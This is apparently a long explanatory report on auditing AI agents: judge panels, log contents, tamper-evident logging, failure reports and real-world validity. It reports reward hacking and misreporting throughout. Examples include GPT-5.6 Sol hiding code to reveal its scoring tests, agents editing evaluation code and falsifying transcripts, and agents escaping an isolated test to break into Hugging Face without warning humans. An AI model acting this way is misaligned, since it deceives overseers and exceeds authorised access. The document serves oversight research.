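The known failures give an estimate of each auditor's TPR, but the other 56 runs don't give its FPR. GPT-5.6 Sol reported problems in 33 of them (59%), but these reports aren't necessarily false positives, because the runs were only known to be free of one particular failure. Ma and colleagues examined four of the findings closely and judged all four to be real problems. In one run, agents told a customer that a promised concession was in place when nobody had recorded it. The researchers chose these four partly because they were easy to trace, so the result doesn't show how many of the other findings were correct.

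### Why a panel of similar judges adds little

Adding a second judge helps less when both judges tend to miss the same violations. If two judges each miss 30% of violations independently, both will miss the same one 9% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, this rises to about 21%.

The *effective number of judges* measures how much independent information a panel provides:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

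Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula is the same as the correction for repeated attempts at one task. If ρ stays the same, adding judges cannot raise n_eff above 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven model families. They had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so

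n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were correct only 90.9% of the time. The panel was 72.0% accurate overall, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and more complex ways of combining the votes helped little. People disagreed about many of these items, and none of the items concerned safety rules, so the exact figures may not carry over to violation counts.

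Newer and more accurate models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model chose the better answer in 300 pairs from a safety data set. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the models individually averaged 71%.

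Changing the prompt doesn't help much either. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, got about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34). Hossain and colleagues found no family effect on one of their data sets, so a vendor can't assume judges from different companies are independent.

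Mixing very different models may help. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to a panel of six advanced ones, n_eff on the safety data rose from 1.96 to 3.11, and the majority vote improved from 67.3% to 71.3%. But on a more general data set, the three advanced models did better alone than the mixed panel. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. For an operator, combining a program that checks tool calls with a model that reads messages is probably more useful than asking several models the same question.

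### What a report should disclose about its judge

For the operator's rule on customer data, a useful disclosure might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

A language model, whose version and prompt we attach, read the full log of each of 2,000 applicable cases. Two people independently labelled a separate set of 400 cases. The model flagged 44 of the 50 violations in that set and 6 of the 350 clean cases. In the 2,000 test cases it flagged 51, and people confirmed 18 of these as violations. The model found too little evidence to decide in 12 other cases, and we count those as violations.

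A reader can use these counts to calculate the TPR (88%) and the FPR (1.7%), along with their margins of error. A reader couldn't calculate either rate from a statement that the judge "agrees with humans 97% of the time". The report should also explain how the two people settled disagreements and where the 50 violations came from, because planted violations may be easier to find than natural ones.

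The vendor should give these figures separately for each important rule, since a judge that recognises unauthorised refunds may be poor at recognising disclosures of personal data. If several models vote, the vendor should report the correlation between their errors as well as the number of judges. When a vendor changes its judge, it should also run the new one on the old logs, so that readers can tell whether the agent's behaviour has changed or only the measurement.

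## What must a test log record, and who could have altered it?

A judge can assess a run only from what the log contains. If the mobile operator's log left out the result of the line lookup, nobody could tell from it that the contract had ended, and the run would look like one where the rule never applied. Buyers also need to know who could have changed the log, since the vendor usually produces it, stores it and benefits from a good result.

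### A log from start to finish

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into the agent's inputs, the execution of the task, and the outputs. The table shows how a log might record the operator's run on line 5 (again invented).

| Part | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Model version of 3 June, prompt version 14, test code version 7c1e | Which system did the operator test? |
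| Input | Restore tool enabled, no approval required | What could the agent do without asking? |
| Input | Full policy text, including the ended-contract rule | Did the agent have the rule in front of it? |
| Input | Task 31, attempt 3 of 4, limit of 60 steps | Which other runs belong with this one? |
| Execution | Step 2: look up line 5. Result: "suspended, contract ended 31 March" | Did the rule apply, and from when? |
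| Execution | Step 4, reasoning: "Bill paid, so I can restore the line" | Did the agent overlook the rule or knowingly ignore it? |
| Execution | Step 4: restore line 5. Result: "active" | Did the agent break the rule, and did the action take effect? |
| Output | Transfer to a colleague; the agent ended the run itself | Did the agent finish, or did it crash or run out of steps? |
| Output | Rule checker version 2, wording of the rule, verdict "violation", steps 2 and 4 cited | Can someone else check the verdict? |
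| Output | No changes to the verdict since the run | Has anyone overruled the judge? |

The inputs are often hard to collect because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider may each add instructions. Kapoor and colleagues found a benchmark with instructions to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models returned an explanation as their answer and lost marks. If the log had included only the benchmark's instructions, this would have looked like the model's mistake.

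The agent's written reasoning can reveal intentions that never lead to an action. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly. An outcome check would score that run the same as one in which the model never considered underperforming. Reasoning is useful evidence only if the model has no incentive to disguise it. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests advanced models, therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids penalizing its models in training for what they write in their reasoning.

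### An existing format: Inspect

Developers don't have to invent a format for all this. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, automatically writes a log for every evaluation. According to the field list in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the main parts are:

- the configuration, including the model and its settings, the version of the task, some software package versions, the approval policy for tools, and the limits on time and steps
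- one entry for each attempt at a task, with the messages, tool events, final output and scores
- overall results
- changes that someone made during or after the evaluation

Some smaller fields are especially useful to an auditor. The log records the version of the test code and flags any changes made since that version was saved, because the version number would then no longer identify the code that ran. It also records when calls to one model fell back to another, which changes the configuration partway through a run.

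The format is open, so other tools can read it. Transluce, which makes the log-analysis tool Docent, provides a converter that turns each Inspect attempt into one Docent run.

By default, Inspect records the exact request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. This saves space, and the log still contains the conversation itself, but an auditor who wants to check exactly what the software sent to the model would need the vendor to turn on full recording before the test.

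If someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old value along with the editor's name, the time and the reason. This is good practice for honest corrections, but the log is an ordinary file, so anyone with write access could replace all of it, including the edit history.

### What logs reveal that scores don't

A buyer who relies on an agent's score assumes that the score reflects the agent's abilities, that the agent will perform equally well in real use, and that it will do so safely. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from published evaluations in which logs gave reason to doubt one of these assumptions.

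Scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to analyse 1,634 logs from three benchmarks and found eight cases in which agents located the official answers online, either in a public copy of the test data or in a research paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. But in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle it hadn't caused, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kirgis and colleagues also describe a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was, and a cybersecurity test that counted refusals as failures, so a model that refused to attack could look like one that was unable to.

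Even a correct score may be a poor guide to real use. In one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, maintainers of the software projects in a popular coding benchmark would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed its tests, often because of poor code quality.

Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details while trying. The researchers checked a sample of the logs that Docent flagged, which provides some evidence that the reported problems were real but doesn't show how many Docent missed.

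Finding a shortcut can be a sign of ability, and it's reasonable to count the result if the shortcut will also be available in real use. But when an agent copies answers from a public test set, its score is little evidence of how it will handle a customer whose problem has no published answer.

### Four principles and a case study

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs:

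1. Decide what the analysis should establish. Someone looking for deleted databases will find few cases and can check each by hand, so the main concern is missing one. A study of which behaviours lead to success has to worry about false alarms too.
2. Check that the log contains everything the question requires. Nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it received.
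3. Write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for labelling the behaviour, and compare the labels with human judgements on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If agents cheat only in runs that they fail anyway, cheating hasn't raised the pass rate.

The fourth principle also includes a warning against inferring causes from such counts. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed in runs where they corrected a mistake partway through. Correcting mistakes may well help, but stronger agents could also be better at both correcting mistakes and succeeding.

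Kirgis and colleagues used the airline part of τ-bench, a set of 50 customer-service tasks, as their case study. They examined results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using pass^5, the probability that an agent passes a task on all five attempts. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then used two language models to assess from the logs and answer keys whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and checked every task by hand.

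A review found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, eight tasks gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or scoring. In one task, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Several of the nine faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it, so the outcome check failed agents for following the policy.

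Removing the flawed tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark had understated performance by nearly 50%. However, they did not repair and rerun those tasks. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the 25 flawed tasks was only about 1.6%, so removing them was bound to almost double the overall figure. The 40% covers only the 25 sound tasks, and agents might do better or worse on corrected versions of the others.

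The logs also showed a difference between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between them would care much more about that difference than about pass^5, since real customers will also ask for exceptions.

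### One model, three results

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on what evaluators find in the logs and how they score it. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

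METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibits. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

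| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Someone who looked only at the outcomes would have counted the cheating as success and reported a figure about 24 times the lowest one. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which were already few. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having found all the cheating, because any it missed would still count as success.

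METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A vendor whose agent interferes with a safety test should also publish the result under each way of treating the interference, as METR did. If the three figures are close, the buyer doesn't need to worry about which method is right.

### How to make changes detectable

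The evidence so far has come from logs that readers assume are genuine. A buyer who doesn't want to rely on the vendor's word can ask for technical protection for the logs, which works in stages.

The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The operator could calculate one for each of its 500 runs, combine them in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one fingerprint remains, called the *root*. This structure is known as a *Merkle tree*. If someone changed "contract ended 31 March" to "contract ends 31 March" in one run, the root would change. An auditor can confirm that a run belongs to the set with about nine other fingerprints and the root, without the other 499 files. However, an operator who controls both the logs and the fingerprints could alter a log and recalculate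 the fingerprints to match.

A *digital signature* links the root to whoever holds a secret key. Outsiders can verify the signature but can't forge it, and the operator can't easily deny having issued the log. But the operator could still alter the log later, sign the new version and present that instead.

An outside witness prevents this. As soon as the tests finish, the operator sends the log's root, a fingerprint of its contents, to an independent party, who records it with the date. If anyone changes the log afterwards, its root will no longer match the recorded one. The witness never has to see the log itself. The operator could still have invented the log before sending the root.

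The operator can show which program produced the log by running the tests in attested hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't tamper with, and issue a signed report containing a fingerprint of the program and its configuration. An auditor compares this fingerprint with the published one for the test software and checks that the key used to sign the log belongs to the protected program. If both checks succeed, the log came from the published test software.

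Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turn these protections into a scale from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it without detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, the operator or the provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs with a root held by an outside witness | The provider, by inventing records before sending the root |
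| 3 | The same, produced in attested hardware | Someone who compromises the hardware or its maker |

A body of evidence gets the grade of the weakest record that its conclusion depends on. An Inspect log on the vendor's own server would normally be grade 1, but even that grade requires that the agent can't access its own log. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that changed the evaluation code to report success. Testers should therefore keep the log and the judge outside the agent's environment.

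Grade 3 still doesn't show that the agent behaved well or that the tests were any good. It shows which program produced the record.

### A genuine log can still be incomplete

Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that these grades describe who could have altered a record, not how much of the events it covers. In their example, a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses for changes had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, the download had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. A fingerprint of such a download can be correct, signed, witnessed and attested, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

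Test logs can have the same problem. UK AISI lists a fix to Inspect that stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript. A genuine log from before that fix could be missing some of the agent's actions.

A vendor could also run a test suite ten times and submit only the best round, even if every entry is signed and witnessed. To prevent this, the operator could send the witness a numbered list of all planned runs before testing begins, then account for each one afterwards.

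Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record should come with a declaration of scope that states whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. An operator's declaration might read: "This log covers 497 of the 500 planned runs in the June suite, which has 125 tasks with four attempts each. We excluded three runs because the simulated customer's software crashed." Without a declaration, an auditor should draw conclusions only about the observed part. This requirement is easy to meet, and for most buyers it is probably more urgent than attested hardware, because vendors can leave things out by accident as well as on purpose.

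### Grading the auditor as well as the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the auditor on the same scale. The grade for control is 0 if the agent or its operators review their own work and 3 if a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor. The grade for shared technology is 0 if the auditor uses the same model, prompts and tools as the system under audit and 3 if they have no learned components in common. The overall grade is the lowest of the control, technology and evidence grades, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it ran the vendor's own model on the agent's own account of events.

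The proposal helpfully brings together several problems that people usually discuss separately, including the tendency of similar models to make the same mistakes. Its estimates of the share of faults that various audits would find call for more caution, because they come from a mathematical model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits.

In their best-known scenario, a company's internal team uses a second agent to recheck a purchasing agent's work from the provider's logs. Both agents use the same model family, and the calculation assumes that 90% of each one's misses have a shared cause. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. Assuming the team reports 60% of those, the audit reveals 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the missed faults. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

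The 5.9% applies to two kinds of fault, including a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The detection rate is zero for two others, including an operator who rewrites the log. The zero follows from the assumption that ordinary provider logs can't reveal such faults, so it isn't a separate finding.

The calculations also show a drawback of summarizing an audit by its lowest grade. An internal team with different technology and attested evidence gets an overall grade of 1, but it finds at least 51.6% of every kind of fault. An audit with grade 2 in all three respects finds only 45.8% of some kinds. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, not just the lowest.

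### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of reading

Logs of real customer service contain names, addresses and payment details. Tests with simulated customers avoid most of this problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that better evidence means keeping more records for longer, and recommend protecting only those that a conclusion depends on. Hashing lets the operator withhold a sensitive entry and give the auditor only its hash, which is enough to verify the rest of the set. The operator should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, or someone could recover a short entry, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility.

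Vendors may also object that logs reveal trade secrets, or that publishing them would leak test answers into the training data of future models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that controlled access can work, but also that it can give the vendor some control over what is published. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

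Test logs can also be too long for one person to read. Kapoor and colleagues' evaluation generated 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls, which would take one person more than 60 working years to read, although much of that text repeats earlier messages. Storing logs is easier than reading them. A single Inspect log can reach several gigabytes, partly because older versions stored the same messages again with every model call, but removing the repetition and improving the compression made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

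Reading at that scale requires language models, and an evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more tests. Kirgis and colleagues argue that closely reading a small set of logs is worth more than additional runs, but they don't measure this, and several of them work for organisations that make log-analysis tools. The better choice probably depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Reading is better for finding out why an agent fails or whether the test is flawed, but rereading 40 clean cases doesn't lower the upper bound on the violation rate.

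Careful readers can disagree about the same log. A team at Amazon separately reviewed the 50 airline tasks and found 24 flawed. Kirgis and colleagues found 25, but only 20 tasks were on both lists. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Kirgis and colleagues concede that analysing logs brings back some of the problems of scoring agents, including unreliable judges, but argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. They also published the verdicts for every task, so readers can check the nine on which the two human reviews differ.

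## What can one worked example of a failure prove?

One failure is enough to disprove the claim that an agent always follows a safety rule, because the rule covers every case in which its condition holds. For example, "the agent never restores a line after seeing that the contract has ended" is false if the agent does it once. No number of clean runs can prove such a claim, though they do lower the upper bound on how often the agent breaks the rule.

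### One violation against any number of clean runs

A violation refutes an exact claim about the configuration in which it occurred. It also refutes a claim about a named test set if the run belongs to that set. A rate claim can still be true, since "fewer than 1 in 100" allows some violations, and so can a claim about a different configuration. Huang therefore lists the ended-contract rule twice, as broken for the ordinary agent and as guaranteed, under stated assumptions, for the agent behind a gate.

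To verify the violation, someone first has to check that the log is genuine, that the rule applied, that the configuration matches the vendor's claim, and that the forbidden action took place. For example, if the agent proposed a restore call and a gate refused it, the call may appear in the log, but it doesn't break a rule against restoring lines.

A run may contain a failure even when several methods find none. Huang checked the 456 telecom runs with four methods: the benchmark's outcome check, the program that applied the twenty rules, a check of whether the agent had evidence for declaring a fault fixed or selling extra data, and a statistical monitor that predicts failures. Together they flagged 407 runs. Huang does not count the other 49 as compliant, because they may contain failures that none of the four methods can detect.

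### A violation with full marks

The recording in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet restored line L1002 shows how little of a log such a proof needs.

| Steps | Log | Ended-contract rule | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Agent looks up the line; the record reads "suspended", with a contract end date of 31 January 2025 | Applies from here | Not relevant |
| 14–27 | Customer pays an overdue bill | No violation yet | Not relevant |
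| 28 | Agent restores the line; result "resumed" | Violation | Not relevant |
| 37 | Agent transfers the customer to a human; result "successful" | Still a violation | Required action present, full marks |

The rule's text and the entries at steps 9–10 and 28 are enough to prove the violation. Nothing later in the run could undo it, because the rule forbids restoring the line at any point after the record appears. If a rule requires a later action, such as a diagnostic after every repair, a reader needs the complete run to prove a violation, because the agent might still comply at the last step.

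The same run refutes a second claim, that full marks mean the agent followed the policy.

The log doesn't show why the agent went ahead. Huang points out that we can't tell from a sequence of events whether an agent broke a rule deliberately or acted on outdated information. The agent may have assumed that the payment had removed the only obstacle, or it may have lost track of a date it had read eighteen steps earlier. A developer could test these explanations by rerunning the task without the overdue bill, and again with the contract date repeated just before the restore call.

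### What an example adds to a count

The 30 violations of this rule in 32 applicable cases show that something is badly wrong, but not what to fix. The example suggests where to look, because the agent restored the line right after a payment.

An example also shows how severe a failure is. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project. In a pass rate, each counts as one failure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a few verified incidents may be all that a safety analysis needs. They are right if even one occurrence would be unacceptable, but an operator that can tolerate an occasional wrongly restored line also needs the rate.

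A developer can also test a repair on a recorded failure. But Huang's replay of the recorded violations stopped once the gate had refused the restore call. The rest of each recording comes from a run in which the line was active again, so it can't show what the agent would do after a refusal. The agent might transfer the customer correctly or tell her that her phone works, and only new, complete runs can settle which.

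Known violations are equally useful for testing monitors. Huang trained one monitor on the benchmark's scores. It detected 161 of the 231 runs that failed the outcome check, which would seem fairly good on its own, but none of the 30 ended-contract violations. A version trained on the ended-contract rule detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs that had not broken the rule.

### What a usable failure report contains

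A report on the mobile operator's run might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version of 3 June, prompt version 14, restore tool enabled without approval |
| Rule | "Do not restore a line after a record has shown that its contract has ended" |
| Steps | Step 2: record shows contract ended 31 March. Step 3: customer pays bill. Step 4: agent restores line. Full log attached |
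| Expected behaviour | Transfer the customer and leave the line suspended |
| Actual behaviour | Restored the line, then transferred the customer |
| Verdict | Rule checker version 2, with its input and decision; a person confirmed it |
| Recurrence | 7 of 10 repeats of the same task |
| Severity | Moderate: free service until staff notice, easy to reverse |
| Repair | Gate that refuses the restore call once such a record has appeared |
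| Retest | No violations in 20 repeats or in 60 new tasks with ended contracts; all 50 permitted restorations still worked |

The recurrence rate excludes the original run because that run is in the report only because it failed. Seven failures in ten repeats give a 95% interval of 35% to 93% for this task alone. If none of the ten repeats had failed, the original run would still be a violation, and the failure could still recur up to 26% of the time.

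Retests also need enough repeats. If a failure occurs in one run out of five and the repair does nothing, five repeats will still all be clean about a third of the time, and it takes 14 repeats to bring that chance below 5%. The permitted restorations in the last row matter because a gate that refused every restore call would pass the other two tests.

### Two proposals for reporting failures

Outsiders find some of the failures in AI systems, but often have no standard way to report them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for common reporting procedures and better protection for independent researchers. It summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors that proposes report forms to help developers sort reports quickly, rewards for people who find flaws, and coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers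 at once. Outsiders could also track whether and how a developer deals with a flaw, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed in 2026 that AI companies systematically log misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious incidents in depth. Investigators, ideally independent of the company, would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

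A standard form is better suited to reporting large numbers of flaws, especially jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But outsiders usually see only what the product did, so their reports will seldom establish a cause. METR's method can reveal much more about the cause, but it takes far more work and depends on the company sharing its records. Neither provides a violation rate, because the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how hard they look.

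### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software weaknesses, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

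| Question | What the investigation found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack; some 95% of the attackers were an internal research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether other models played a small part |
| Did they know it was out of bounds? | Agents recognised this in their reasoning, and it rarely stopped them | Whether they would do worse things in other circumstances |
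| Did anyone warn a human? | A handful of agents considered it and none did | Whether the automated search missed any |
| Did they falsify their transcripts? | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small tests | Whether subtler falsification went undetected |
| Why did the attack fade? | Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th | What stopped them, and whether they would otherwise have achieved their goal |

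Accounts of the motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's report similarly describes agents inferring that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already thought their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. These agents believed a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any that cheated, but OpenAI had no such check in place.

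The difference affects which repair would work. Guarding the answers more closely would do little about the cause that Wijk and colleagues describe, but removing impossible tasks might help a lot. They estimate that 30–40% of the test's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

The investigation also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis, although instances of the same model had joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic, and the analysis didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but can't rule them out.

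OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation left out half of what METR's proposal asks for. The researchers also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could read what it had done but not repeat the incident or test an explanation on it.

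The incident refutes any claim that this test environment kept agents isolated. It doesn't refute claims about OpenAI's products, because the models ran without the cyber safeguards and other controls that OpenAI uses in those products. Wijk and colleagues think the missing safeguards would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not assess this.

### Repairs that leave the cause in place

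OpenAI's chronology shows how a developer can repair one failure after another without removing what causes them. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that it couldn't complete without internet access, and tried to get it through the internal service that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes on the service. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a group of agents using it as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

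The service broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages and had reached the internet again.

Each repair closed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to persist. OpenAI also notes that the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Replaying the June failure would have correctly shown that the old route was closed, but this would have been of little use.

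The mobile operator could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its agent treats every paid bill as permission to grant whatever the customer wants, a gate on the restore tool will prevent only one of the resulting violations. The retest should therefore also cover other rules the agent might break for the same reason.

### Random examples beside selected ones

A vendor can publish its mildest failures, and a critic can pick the most alarming ones. Selection can also mislead people who are trying to be thorough. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the team drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the team could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded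 that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them. They learned only during this last stage that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. A reader of the original 285 transcripts would have missed most of what happened, even if every one had been accurate and relevant.

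Unlike selected examples, random ones can also be used to estimate how often something happens. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that gave other agents hundreds of assignments. That example alone doesn't show how far the agent's influence spread, but 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

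Vendors should therefore publish random examples beside the selected ones. The mobile operator, with 10 violations in 40 applicable cases, could publish the worst violation, three chosen at random from the other nine, and ten cases chosen at random from all 40. The three random violations would show whether the worst one is typical, and the ten cases would let readers check some of the runs that the judge passed. An outside witness should choose the run numbers, because the operator could otherwise redraw until it got a sample it liked.

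Random drawing will seldom turn up rare failures, so the vendor also has to search for those and publish them deliberately.

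## Do test results hold against attackers and in real use?

Examples drawn at random from the operator's logs fairly represent its tests. But a claim about how often the agent breaks its rules also covers untested calls, including calls from people who want it to break them. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't make the tests more like those calls.

### When live cases differ from test cases

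Suppose the operator tests its agent on 1,000 calls about ended contracts. In 900 of them, the simulated customer accepts that only a colleague can renew the contract, and the agent wrongly restores the line 9 times. In the other 100, the customer argues, and the agent wrongly restores the line 20 times. Real customers whose lines have been cut off argue more often, say in half of these calls.

| Kind of call | Violation rate | Share of test calls | Share of live calls |
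|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accepts the answer | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Customer argues | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall violation rate | | 2.9% | 10.5% |

The agent behaves the same way in both columns, but the overall rate more than triples because the mix of calls changes. The overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of call, weighted by how common that kind is.

An operator that knows the live shares, perhaps from recordings of past calls, can correct the rate without new tests. But the corrected rate is less certain because it depends heavily on the 100 calls with arguments. A 95% interval for 20 violations in 100 calls runs from about 13% to 29%, so the live rate could be from about 7% to 15%.

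Reweighting can't correct for cases the tests left out. If 5% of live calls go through an interpreter and the test suite has no such calls, the agent might break the rule in all of them. A 1% upper bound on the violation rate for the other calls then becomes a bound of almost 6% for all calls.

Deliberately hard tests, such as those OpenAI uses, probably overstate the everyday violation rate. But they don't provide an upper bound on that rate, because real users may create difficulties the tests' designers never thought of.

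A recent cybersecurity test had many such differences at once. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network's research systems in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the model succeeds on this network at least about 78% of the time.

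Those 12 runs can't show how the model would do against a real company, because Zero Energy had no security team, no real users and no cloud services. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than it intended. The test may overstate the danger for these reasons, but it may also understate it, since AISI thinks bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

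In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluator Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. Both can be right, since the other available evidence is often weaker.

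### What an attack success rate depends on

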